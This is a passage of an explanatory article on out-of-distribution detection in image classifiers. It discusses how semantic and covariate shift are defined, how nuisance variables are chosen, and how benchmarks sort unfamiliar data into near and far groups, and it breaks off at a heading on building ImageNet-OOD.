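# Semantic novelty, covariate shift and the choice of nuisance variables

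## What are novelty, covariate shift and nuisance variables?

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples and then receives inputs outside that set. Novelty detection is the task of identifying inputs so unfamiliar that the model's answer should not be trusted. Almost every new input differs from the training examples in some way, but most differences do not matter, since a dog in poor light, for example, is still a dog. Researchers therefore distinguish semantic shift, roughly a new kind of thing, from covariate shift, a new appearance of a familiar kind. Nuisance variables are the features that a model should disregard.

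Developers train a classifier to label pictures "dog" or "cat", using daylight photographs of cats and ten breeds of dog. In use, it receives five pictures: a dog photographed at night, a sketch of a dog, a dog of an eleventh breed, a wolf, and a piece of woven cloth. Which of these are new?

On the most literal reading, all five pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD). The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, described by the probability P(x, y) of each pairing of an image x with a label y. An input from that process is in-distribution, and an input from any other process is OOD. Photographing ten breeds of dog and some cats by day yields no sketches, wolves or night scenes. But hardly anyone would want an alarm for all five pictures. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, called OOD detection without a stated context "too broad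 to be meaningful". A change of camera or image compression also alters the distribution, and a useful classifier should still work after such changes.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector is a rule that gives each input a novelty score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The 2016 paper took the score from the classifier itself. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes. The novelty score can be one minus the largest of these probabilities. If the dog classifier gives a picture 0.98 for "dog" and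 0.02 for "cat", the score is 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.45.

Suppose the detector gives these scores (the numbers are invented) to one ordinary photograph and the five odd pictures:

| Input | Novelty score |
|---|---|
| Dog of a familiar breed, by day | 0.02 |
| Dog of an unseen breed | 0.05 |
| Dog at night | 0.10 |
| Wolf | 0.20 |
| Sketch of a dog | 0.30 |
| Woven cloth | 0.45 |

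A threshold of 0.15 flags the wolf, the sketch and the cloth. Raising it to 0.25 means the wolf is no longer flagged, but the sketch still is. No threshold can flag the wolf without also flagging the sketch, because the sketch has the higher score.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, over all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. With six scores, it can be calculated by counting pairs. If the developers regard only the wolf and the cloth as novel, there are two novel inputs and four familiar ones, which make eight pairs. The cloth scores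 higher than all four familiar pictures and the wolf scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%.

If the developers also want unseen breeds flagged, there are three novel inputs and three familiar ones, which make nine pairs. The cloth scores higher than all three familiar inputs, the wolf higher than two and the unseen breed higher than one, so the AUROC falls to 6/9, about 67%. If everything outside the training distribution counts as new, all five odd pictures score higher than the one ordinary photograph, and the AUROC is 100%. The detector and its scores are the same in all three cases, and only the list of what should count as new changes.

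A more familiar weakness of AUROC is that it doesn't account for how rare novel inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wolves and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures. If one picture in a thousand shows a wolf, the detector raises about 55 false alarms for every wolf it catches. For this reason, Ahmed and Courville used average precision instead of AUROC, since it reflects the share of flagged inputs that are novel.

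A high softmax probability is also a poor guide on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its preferred digit a probability of 91% on average. Real digits mostly received higher probabilities, so ranking inputs by probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. But a single score cannot show what kind of difference is involved. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, under mild conditions, quite different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores, in which case no test on the score alone can tell them apart.

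### Covariate shift and semantic shift

In covariate shift, P(x), the distribution of images, changes between training and use, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. In semantic shift, every label in the test data had probability zero in training. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a set of test images for models that combine vision and language, gives both formal definitions.

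"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable, and "covariate shift" comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). His examples were sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the observed covariate is distributed differently than in the whole population. A survey of income by age, for example, might reach too many pensioners. The relation between age and income is the same in the sample as in the country, but a simple model fitted to the sample will fit pensioners best. Shimodaira proposed weighting each observation by how common its covariate is in the population divided by how common it is in the sample. The weights help when the model is too simple to capture the true relation, but if the model is correctly specified, unweighted fitting is best in large samples.

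This remedy needs the sample to contain at least a few people of every age. Weighting cannot correct a survey that reached nobody under thirty, and a classifier trained on photographs has a similar problem when given a sketch. Jaziri and colleagues still count such cases as covariate shift, because their definition includes regions of input space that the training data does not cover. This extension is natural, but where P(x) is zero in training, the training distribution does not determine P(y|x), so there is no training value for the test value to equal. Saying that the label is unchanged then means that whoever assigns the labels would call a sketch of a dog a dog. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes this dependence on the labeller explicit by treating the label as a function of the image, and it allows that function to stand for human labellers.

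Definitions of semantic shift vary as well. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) requires only that P(y) differ between training and test. By that definition, a cat shelter can cause a semantic shift if it starts sending the classifier four cats for every dog, even if it sends no unfamiliar animals. Jaziri and colleagues call a change in the frequency of known labels "label shift" and reserve "semantic shift" for classes absent from training. Of the two definitions, only the stricter one matches the everyday idea of something new.

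With the labels "dog" and "cat", the night photograph and the sketch are covariate shift, while the wolf and the cloth are semantic shift. The wolf is much closer to the training data than the cloth, so the wolf is called near-OOD and the cloth far-OOD. The dog of an unseen breed is also covariate shift, but only because the developers labelled every dog "dog". If they had used the names of the ten breeds instead, the same photograph would be semantic shift, because its breed would not be among the training labels.

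Some benchmarks require a model to recognise an unfamiliar breed as a member of a known class, while others require it to flag the breed as an anomaly. *BREEDS* (2020) tested whether models can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when the only dogs in the training data are poodles and terriers. A year earlier, Ahmed and Courville had proposed a benchmark of twelve kinds of hound in which each kind in turn is left out of training and then serves as the anomaly. Both benchmarks use photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Under the label "canine", the wolf would also be an unseen variety of a known class.

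Visual resemblance does not help much in deciding such cases. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), a semantic anomaly can be very close to normal examples in raw features such as pixel values. A photo of a husky in a snowy field may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a photo of a wolf in the same field than to a pencil drawing of the same husky.

The definitions also don't imply that a detector should ignore covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a branch of the field, sensory anomaly detection, whose purpose is to flag it. Its uses include industrial inspection and recognizing forged artworks. An inspector wants to find a scratch on a part, for example, even though a scratched part is still the same kind of part.

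Both definitions also assume a list of labels. Models that answer in free text may not have one, and Lin and colleagues argue that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar categories is ill-defined for these models.

### Nuisance variables

The word "nuisance" entered statistics some sixty years before "covariate shift". MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (N)* and David's *First (?) Occurrence of Common Terms in Probability and Statistics* (1998) both trace "nuisance parameter" to a 1940 paper by the statistician Harold Hotelling. Hotelling had in mind hypothesis tests in which "unknown and undesired parameters" affect the result. The textbook case is a test of the mean of a normal distribution whose variance is unknown. The variance is of no interest, but the test has to allow for it. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine fills bottles evenly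 would instead test the variance and treat the mean as the nuisance. According to MacTutor, the phrase "parameter of interest" appeared only in 1956.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) adapts the idea of a nuisance to machine learning. It defines a nuisance for a task y as any random variable n that affects the data x but carries no information about y, so that I(n; y) = 0. Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing n reduces uncertainty about y. It is zero exactly when n and y are independent.

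Under this definition, whether a variable is a nuisance depends on y. Suppose a collection of pictures is one quarter black Labradors, one quarter white Samoyeds, one quarter black cats and one quarter white cats, and let n be coat colour. If y is "dog" or "cat", half of the black animals are dogs and so are half of the white ones, so I(n; y) = 0 and colour is a nuisance. Now let y be "Labrador", "Samoyed" or "cat" for the same pictures. The uncertainty about y is 1.5 bits before the colour is known and 1 bit afterwards, because two equally likely answers remain. Colour therefore provides half a bit of information about y and is no longer a nuisance.

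Achille and Soatto also proved that for any joint distribution of data x and discrete labels y, there is a nuisance variable n, independent of y, such that x is a function of y and n alone. So whatever labels a designer picks, everything else in the picture can go into n. In these terms, a shift is covariate if n takes unusual values while the picture still shows which known label is right, and semantic if y takes a value it never had in training.

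For novelty detection, however, this definition is incomplete, because it depends only on whether a feature helps to tell the known classes apart. Suppose that leg length relative to the body varies in the same way among the dogs and the cats in the training set, and that wolves have relatively longer legs than all of them. Leg length is then a nuisance variable for telling dogs from cats, and a classifier can discard it without losing accuracy, but a novelty detector would lose the best evidence that a wolf is neither.

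Some researchers use "nuisance" differently. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, considered photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and penguins, mostly near snow. The background predicts the animal, so I(n; y) is well above zero and the background fails Achille and Soatto's test. Puli and colleagues still called it a nuisance, because its link to the label can change from one set of photographs to the next while the way an animal and a background combine to form a picture stays the same. Their definition also depends on the range of settings in which the designer expects the model to work. They noted that one training distribution cannot reveal which links will change, since every link is fixed within a single distribution.

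### Two versions of the thesis

One might conclude from these definitions that the line between semantic and covariate shift is a choice rather than a fact about the data. This thesis has a weak and a strong version, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The weak version is that the images alone do not determine which differences are new kinds and which are new appearances. Drawing that line requires a set of labels, a task, or knowledge of where the model will be used. Ahmed and Courville held a similar view. In their example, a kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should identify the bed regardless of the room. The examples of the unseen breed and the coat colours support the same view. A method that could reliably tell nuisances from meaningful differences using unlabelled images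 alone, whatever the task, would refute the weak version.

According to the strong version, values determine where the line falls. On this view, calling a difference a nuisance means judging that it does not matter, which depends on what people care about and which mistakes they are willing to accept. The strong version does not follow from the weak one, because the information needed from outside the data might be factual. Biological facts might make wolves and dogs different kinds of animal, the causal process behind the images might separate lighting from anatomy, or a count of the model's errors might show which changes it can handle. The choice might also be just a convention, as when a developer reuses an old dataset's labels because they are available. The strong version is true only if these alternatives fail or turn out to depend on someone's priorities.

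## How is unfamiliar data sorted into near and far, semantic and covariate?

Testing a novelty detector requires a set of pictures that count as new. The people who build these tests, called benchmarks, have used several criteria to choose the pictures, and the same pictures can be put in different groups depending on the criterion.

### Two axes

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) proposed placing every shift on two axes, semantic and covariate, to reconcile two research communities that worked largely apart. One tested detectors on images from a different dataset, while the other, called open-set recognition, tested them on unseen categories.

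In their scheme, an image has many attributes, such as its colours, its textures or the shape of a bird's beak. Y_S is the set of attributes that determine the category label, and Y_C is the set of those that can vary without changing it. A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of Y_S between training and test, and a covariate shift is a change in the distribution of Y_C. Their example is a car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. Encountering a bicycle is a semantic shift for this system, and encountering cars at night is a covariate shift.

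Which attributes belong to Y_S depends on the labels, as the unseen breed example showed. The definition also doesn't specify whether only the training labels count. Leg length belongs to Y_C for the dog-and-cat classifier if only those labels count, but to Y_S if "wolf" counts as a label too.

An earlier passage of the same paper defines semantic shift differently, as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. Under that definition, relabelling pictures of huskies as "wolf" would be a semantic shift, but adding new pictures of wolves would not, because they change P(x). Yang and colleagues make the general point that a shift in P(y) also shifts P(x). The definition in terms of attributes fits the experiments better.

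For the semantic axis, Wang and colleagues treated the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, as known and drew unseen classes from the much larger ImageNet-21K. They also used a collection of 200 bird species, with some held out and graded "easy" or "hard" by how closely their visual attributes match those of the training species. For the covariate axis, they used ImageNet-C, which contains ordinary ImageNet pictures altered with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. They also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds.

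One of their detectors uses the maximum logit, the largest raw output of the classifier before the softmax. On a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier, it separated ordinary test images from artistic renditions of known classes with an AUROC of 86.7%. The AUROC was lower for unseen ImageNet classes, at 80.3% for the easy ones and 75.1% for the hard ones, and lowest for corrupted images of known classes, at 67.9%.

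Whether 86.7% is a good result depends on the detector's purpose. Wang and colleagues count it as a success because classifiers become less accurate on such images, so a warning would be useful. For a developer who wants alarms only for new classes, it means the detector raises false alarms on paintings. To reconcile the two aims, Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure that rewards accepting images the model classifies correctly and flagging those it would get wrong, which brings the task close to failure detection.

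Their other main finding concerns Outlier Exposure, a method that adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the method raised the maximum-logit detector's average AUROC on six outside datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%. On the larger benchmark, it lowered the average for semantic shift from 84.1% to 80.8% when the unrelated images came from Places, a collection of scenes, and to 71.1% when they came from a set of 15 million web photographs. Wang and colleagues traced the improvement on CIFAR-10 to a chance resemblance between the unrelated training images and the "unknown" test images. The detector did worse when the two sets were less alike.

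Maximum logit and a related score called energy performed best at both scales. Both depend on how strongly an image activates the network's features, and unfamiliar images tend to activate them less strongly.

Wang and colleagues wrote that there is "no uniquely optimal framing" and mentioned alternatives to the two axes, including one that tracks attributes such as shape and pose separately. They also argued that small datasets without an explicit taxonomy, such as CIFAR, are poorly suited to defining semantic shift. The semantic axis therefore depends on a taxonomy that people drew up beforehand.

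### Four meanings of near and far

"Near" and "far" grade inputs that already count as new, most commonly by how similar they are in meaning to the known data. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near-OOD data as unseen classes that are semantically similar to the known ones, and far-OOD data as datasets that differ substantially in content or domain. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that locate objects in images. Its builders listed categories close to those of Pascal VOC, a standard dataset for this task. They first put images containing a listed category in the near group and all others in the far group, then enlarged both groups. For models trained on BDD, a dataset of driving scenes, they judged the OOD images so distant that they added a third grade, "farther".

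*OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, defines near and far differently. Its near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only by a semantic shift, while its far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition.

The two criteria often agree, because datasets of things remote in meaning tend to look different too, but they can disagree. A pencil sketch of a wolf is close in meaning to a dog classifier's training data, but it is far under the OpenOOD definition because its style differs. A teapot photographed in the same daylight and with the same camera as the dogs is remote in meaning, but it arguably differs only by semantic shift, which would make it near under that definition.

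A third criterion is difficulty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) still sorts datasets by content and meaning for CIFAR. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which both show particular objects, and the far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. This sorting was harder for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so diverse that almost any picture resembles one of them. For ImageNet-1K, the paper therefore sorts datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, labelling the hard ones near-OOD and the easy ones far-OOD.

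This makes the common observation that detectors do better on far-OOD data partly circular. It is an empirical finding on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it follows from how the groups were made. Difficulty also depends on the model. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, were generally stronger on far-OOD data, while an ordinary classifier could be strong on near-OOD data. A better detector could therefore change which group a dataset belongs to.

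The mixed usage was still current in 2026. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) state both OpenOOD criteria and use each where it applies. They measured how sharply a model's loss curves when its parameters change slightly. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was about 6 times as high for near-OOD data as for familiar data, and about 17 times as high for far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, the factors were about 1.7 and 2.8. The two increases are not quite evidence for the same thing, because the CIFAR result relates curvature to content, while the ImageNet result relates it partly to the difficulty that earlier detectors had.

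Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, replaced such judgments with a measurement. They used CLIP, which encodes images and texts in one shared feature space, so a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". In this space, they computed four distances between each outside dataset and the known data. Two compare the overall spread of the images. The third is the average distance from an outside image to the nearest known class, represented by the mean of its images, and the fourth is the distance to the nearest class name. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far.

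The procedure is fairly stable. Three versions of CLIP put the datasets in much the same order on three of the four distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth, distance to class names, varied a good deal between versions. A second clustering algorithm produced identical groups, so the groups are not arbitrary once the encoder and distances are fixed. But all three encoders are versions of CLIP, and a different kind of model might order the datasets differently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also caution that CLIP may represent some differences poorly, such as those between aircraft variants or between an undamaged part and a scratched one.

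The group assigned to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, depends on the criterion used. When CIFAR-10 is the known data, Zhang and colleagues place SVHN in the far group, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier place it in the middle group, partly because they use three groups instead of two. Their method places SVHN in the far group when TinyImageNet is the known data, so its position also depends on what the model was trained on.

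The grouping also affects which detectors appear to be best. For a vision transformer (a type of neural network) trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors were statistically tied for first place on far-OOD data under OpenOOD's two-group split. With three groups, one detector led on mid-OOD data and two others led on far-OOD data.

### Sorting by spatial frequency

All the criteria so far rely on labels, somebody's judgment of similarity or a trained model. The weak version of the thesis is that images alone are not enough to tell which differences are new kinds and which are new appearances. A criterion that used only the pixels would count against this, and spatial frequency is a candidate.

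Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from low-frequency ones that span the whole frame to high-frequency ones that repeat every few pixels. The low frequencies carry large shapes and gradual shading, and the high frequencies carry sharp edges, fine texture and noise. One could define semantic content as the low frequencies and covariate content as the high ones. This works for some familiar cases. If the camera adds a little grain to a photograph of a dog, mainly the high frequencies change and the picture still shows a dog.

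Textures are a harder test. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on the Describable Textures dataset, which sorts pictures of surfaces into 47 descriptions, and used held-out textures as near-OOD data. Suppose such a classifier was trained on woven cloth and is then shown knitted cloth in the same colour and lighting. The two differ mostly in how the threads run. If the threads are fine, the difference lies in the high frequencies, so it would count as a covariate shift under the definition even though the label has changed. A hairline scratch on an inspected part poses the same problem.

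The definition also makes the opposite error. A picture's average brightness is its lowest-frequency component, at zero frequency. When the developers' dog walks out at night, the largest change may be a drop in brightness, which this definition would count as semantic even though lighting is a standard example of a covariate.

Choosing different frequency bands for different tasks, such as high frequencies for cloth and middle ones for dogs, could repair the definition. But the task would then determine which frequencies carry meaning, so the criterion would no longer use the pixels alone. These cases show that frequency by itself does not separate semantic from covariate shift, but they do not rule out every criterion based only on pixels.

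### A graded scale

The schemes described so far sort data into a few groups. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that the difference between such groups is one of degree. They compared it to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and nobody can say when it stops being a heap. For example, ImageNet-1K contains the label "African elephant", while ImageNet-21K also has "African bush elephant", so a benchmark that relies on label names would count the bush elephant as new. Long and colleagues proposed measuring how far each image has shifted instead of debating whether it is out-of-distribution.

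Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift), needs separate measures of semantic and covariate shift. They learned to separate the two from text, because captions are easy to edit and large image collections seldom have labels for style or lighting. They then transferred the separation to images through CLIP's shared feature space.

The procedure starts with a caption such as "a sketch of a wolf" and two altered versions of it. One keeps the style and changes the object ("a sketch of a teapot"), and the other keeps the object and changes the style ("a blurry photo of a wolf"). CLIP turns each caption into a list of numbers. A matrix W rotates this list, after which the first half of the numbers serves as the semantic part and the second half as the covariate part. Training adjusts W to reduce two quantities:

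L_sem = d_sem(original, new style) − d_sem(original, new object) + α

L_cov = d_cov(original, new object) − d_cov(original, new style) + α

d_sem and d_cov are distances within the semantic half and the covariate half, and α is a fixed margin. Reducing L_sem pulls the two wolf captions together in the semantic half and pushes the wolf and the teapot apart. Reducing L_cov pulls the two sketches together in the covariate half and pushes the two wolf captions apart. A further term keeps W very close to a pure rotation, so the transformation loses no information.

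To check the separation, Long and colleagues used each half to classify ImageNet-1K images by comparing them with class names. The full CLIP features gave 70.1% accuracy, the semantic half 67.5% and the covariate half 7.3%. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, the semantic half did slightly better than the full features (66.8% against 64.8%). The separation is good but incomplete. The covariate half's accuracy on ImageNet-1K is well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, so this half still contains a fair amount of information about the object.

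They then measured how far each ImageNet-21K image lies from the ImageNet-1K images in each half, using the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. Dividing each distance into eight levels gave a grid of 64 subsets, with more than 11 million images in total. The lowest semantic levels contain marginal cases, such as subspecies of known animals, and the highest contain plainly different things, such as a gasket.

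The grid is very uneven. Among the images at the lowest semantic level, 91% are also at one of the two lowest covariate levels. At the highest semantic level, the share is below 2%. Unfamiliar objects may tend to appear in unfamiliar kinds of picture, or some of the object information may have leaked into the covariate half. Either way, experimenters using natural photographs cannot easily vary one kind of shift while holding the other constant. Long and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make a second dataset, Syn-IS, which combines ImageNet-21K labels with 51 visual styles, from film noir to papercut, and has 5,000 images in each of the 64 subsets.

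They tested eight detectors on an ImageNet-1K classifier. In each test, the detector had to separate one subset from ordinary ImageNet-1K images. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each step up the scale for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Semantic step, real images | Covariate step, real images | Semantic step, generated images | Covariate step, generated images |
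|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

On real images, semantic distance had the larger effect on most detectors. Their AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest semantic levels. AUROC changed much less for GradNorm, which uses the size of the classifier's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the classifier's features. Long and colleagues suggest that these two rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

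For several detectors, covariate shift had opposite effects on real photographs and generated images. A more unusual appearance made new classes slightly harder to detect in real photographs, while a more unusual style often made them easier to detect in generated images. For the detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the known classes, a step in style mattered slightly more than a step in meaning on the generated images. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the shift. They think a moderate change in appearance obscures the object, while a drastic one such as papercut is so conspicuous that the detector reacts to the change itself. The results on generated images are also harder to interpret because the classifier can partly tell these images from real photographs, whatever their style.

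IS-OOD removes the need for a sharp boundary between old and new data, but researchers must still decide which differences are semantic and which are covariate. That choice is in dispute. Long and colleagues chose the captions that define a change of object and those that define a change of style. They counted only style, image augmentation and lighting as covariates, and noted that other researchers could change the list.

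Whether an unfamiliar background counts as a semantic or a covariate shift depends on the list. ImageNet-21K has labels such as "beach" and "snow", so Long and colleagues treat backgrounds as semantic content. In Waterbirds, which Wang and colleagues use for the covariate axis, the background changes without changing the label. A known bird in front of unfamiliar scenery is therefore a covariate shift in the Waterbirds benchmark but may register as a semantic shift in the ImageNet-21K one. This supports the weak version of the thesis, because the images are compatible with both treatments. It offers little support for the strong version, because the difference seems to come from which labels a dataset happened to contain, and nobody had to weigh one kind of error against another.

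Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" and argue that their method introduces less personal bias than sorting images by hand. The method applies one rule to every image, but people chose the rule and the captions, and CLIP learned to measure similarity from captions that other people wrote. CLIP may also be unreliable in some fields. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that, when the known classes were textures, CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting near-OOD images, and a small classifier trained on textures did much better.

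### When "new" images show familiar things

Whatever the criterion, a test is fair only if the images it treats as new really are new. Many benchmarks take one dataset as known and another, with different class names, as novel, but the images in the second may still show objects from the known classes. For example, a harbour photograph in a collection of scenes will often contain a ship, which is one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

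Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from Places365, a large collection of scenes, because their content overlapped with CIFAR. They also removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet, about 12% of its 10,000 test images.

An overlap of this size can distort a comparison. Suppose that 12% of the supposedly new images show known objects, and that the detector rightly gives them the same scores as familiar images and ranks every truly new image above every familiar one. Its AUROC is 0.88 × 100% + 0.12 × 50% = 94%, although it has made no mistake. A worse detector that flagged the harbour pictures because of their unusual composition could score higher. For comparison, the method Park and colleagues proposed in 2026 improved average AUROC on cleaned test sets by 1.63%.

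For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues included NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues curated by hand to exclude anything belonging to an ImageNet-1K class. According to Long and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that detectors perform better once such objects are removed from a test set. Long and colleagues report a similar pattern, with maximum softmax probability reaching an AUROC of 68.0% on the whole of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the part with larger semantic shifts, where fewer labels overlap. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the overlap, because images with larger semantic shifts would be easier to detect even if every label were perfect.

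Hand-checking also requires a decision about what a picture shows. Long and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "athlete" in which the athlete wears a T-shirt, and T-shirts are a known class. The picture is new if it is classed by its main subject, but not if any known object in the frame counts. A checker who removes the picture has adopted the second, stricter rule, which assumes that the classifier should recognise any known object in the frame.

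A different overlap affects detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared both in these examples and in the test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turned detection into ordinary classification, because the detector had already learned what the "unknown" classes look like. They removed this overlap in version 1.5. Their main tests compare new classes with ordinary test images. An additional setting, full-spectrum detection, also requires detectors to accept altered images of known classes.

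Their formal definition does not quite match this treatment. The definition is roughly that one distribution is out-of-distribution relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. Sketches of dogs meet this definition if the training data contains no sketches. Yet in the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues go by the label and count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog.

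### The five pictures under each scheme

The table below applies each scheme to the five pictures that the dog-and-cat classifier received. "Familiar" means that the scheme does not grade the picture as near or far because its label is "dog". The difficulty row uses the invented novelty scores from the earlier example. The CLIP distance and IS-OOD entries are estimates, since both schemes require a measurement. If the training labels were breed names, the entries for the dog of an unseen breed would change to "semantic" in the first row and "near" in the second.

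| Scheme | Dog at night | Sketch of a dog | Dog of an unseen breed | Wolf | Woven cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes (Wang and colleagues) | Covariate | Covariate | Covariate | Semantic | Both |
| Similarity of meaning (*Towards Open World Detection*) | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Near | Far |
| Added covariate shift (*OpenOOD*) | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Near | Far, if a close-up of a surface counts as a change of appearance |
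| Difficulty (Zhang and colleagues, for ImageNet) | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Near (score 0.20) | Far (score 0.45) |
| CLIP distance (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier) | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Probably near | Probably far |
| Spatial frequency | Semantic, because overall brightness changes | Both | Semantic if the body shape is new, covariate if only the coat is | Semantic in its outline, covariate in its fur | Both |
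| IS-OOD (Long and colleagues) | Low semantic, moderate covariate | Low semantic, high covariate | Low on both scales | Low to moderate semantic, low covariate | High semantic, probably high covariate |

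## Do detectors respond to new kinds of thing or to new appearances?

A benchmark labels some pictures as new, but a detector computes its score without seeing those labels. The score may depend on some other difference between the new and familiar pictures. If all the wolves in a test were photographed with a grainier camera than the dogs, a detector that measures only grain will appear to recognise wolves. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments that vary the kind of object and its appearance separately.

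### How the scores work

Logit-based detectors use the classifier's logits, the raw outputs it produces for each known class. Suppose the dog-and-cat classifier gives a photograph a logit of 10 for "dog" and 6 for "cat". The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so it gives "dog" a probability of about 98%, both for this photograph and for a faint picture with logits of 5 and 1. But the maximum logit falls from 10 to 5, and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, falls by the same amount. Both scores therefore fall when activation is weak, which can result from blur as well as from an unfamiliar object.

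Feature-based detectors use the layer just before the logits, where the network encodes each picture as a list of numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far this list is from those of the closest training images. A Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class average and gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second. ViM measures how much of the list lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary, and combines the result with the logits. None of these formulas distinguishes a deviation caused by a new animal from one caused by pencil lines.

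### Photographs and sketches in DomainNet

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of the 345 object classes in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They used photographs of the other 172 classes as a purely semantic shift, sketches of the training classes as a purely covariate shift, and sketches of the other classes as both at once. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each set from photographs of the training classes.

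| Detector | New classes, photographs | Known classes, sketches | New classes, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75.1% | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| ODIN | 69.9% | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 53.6% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| DeConf-C | 69.8% | 84.5% | 89.1% |

Hsu and colleagues based their own detector, DeConf-C, on the observation that softmax probabilities are conditional on the picture belonging to a known class. Suppose a picture has a 10% chance of coming from the training distribution and a 9% chance of both coming from it and showing a dog. If the picture does come from the training distribution, the probability of "dog" is 0.09 / 0.10 = 90%, which looks confident although the picture is probably unfamiliar. Hsu and colleagues built a classifier whose logits are also a numerator divided by a denominator, and took the novelty score from the numerator.

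Every detector in the table was worst at detecting the new classes when they appeared as photographs. Compared with maximum softmax probability, DeConf-C scored 9 points higher on sketches of known classes and about 5 points lower on photographs of new ones, so its advantage on DomainNet came from reacting more strongly to style. The experiment doesn't establish that detectors are more sensitive to style in general, because the two changes have no common unit. Going from a photograph to a sketch may be a larger change than going from one class to another.

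### Building ImageNet-OOD

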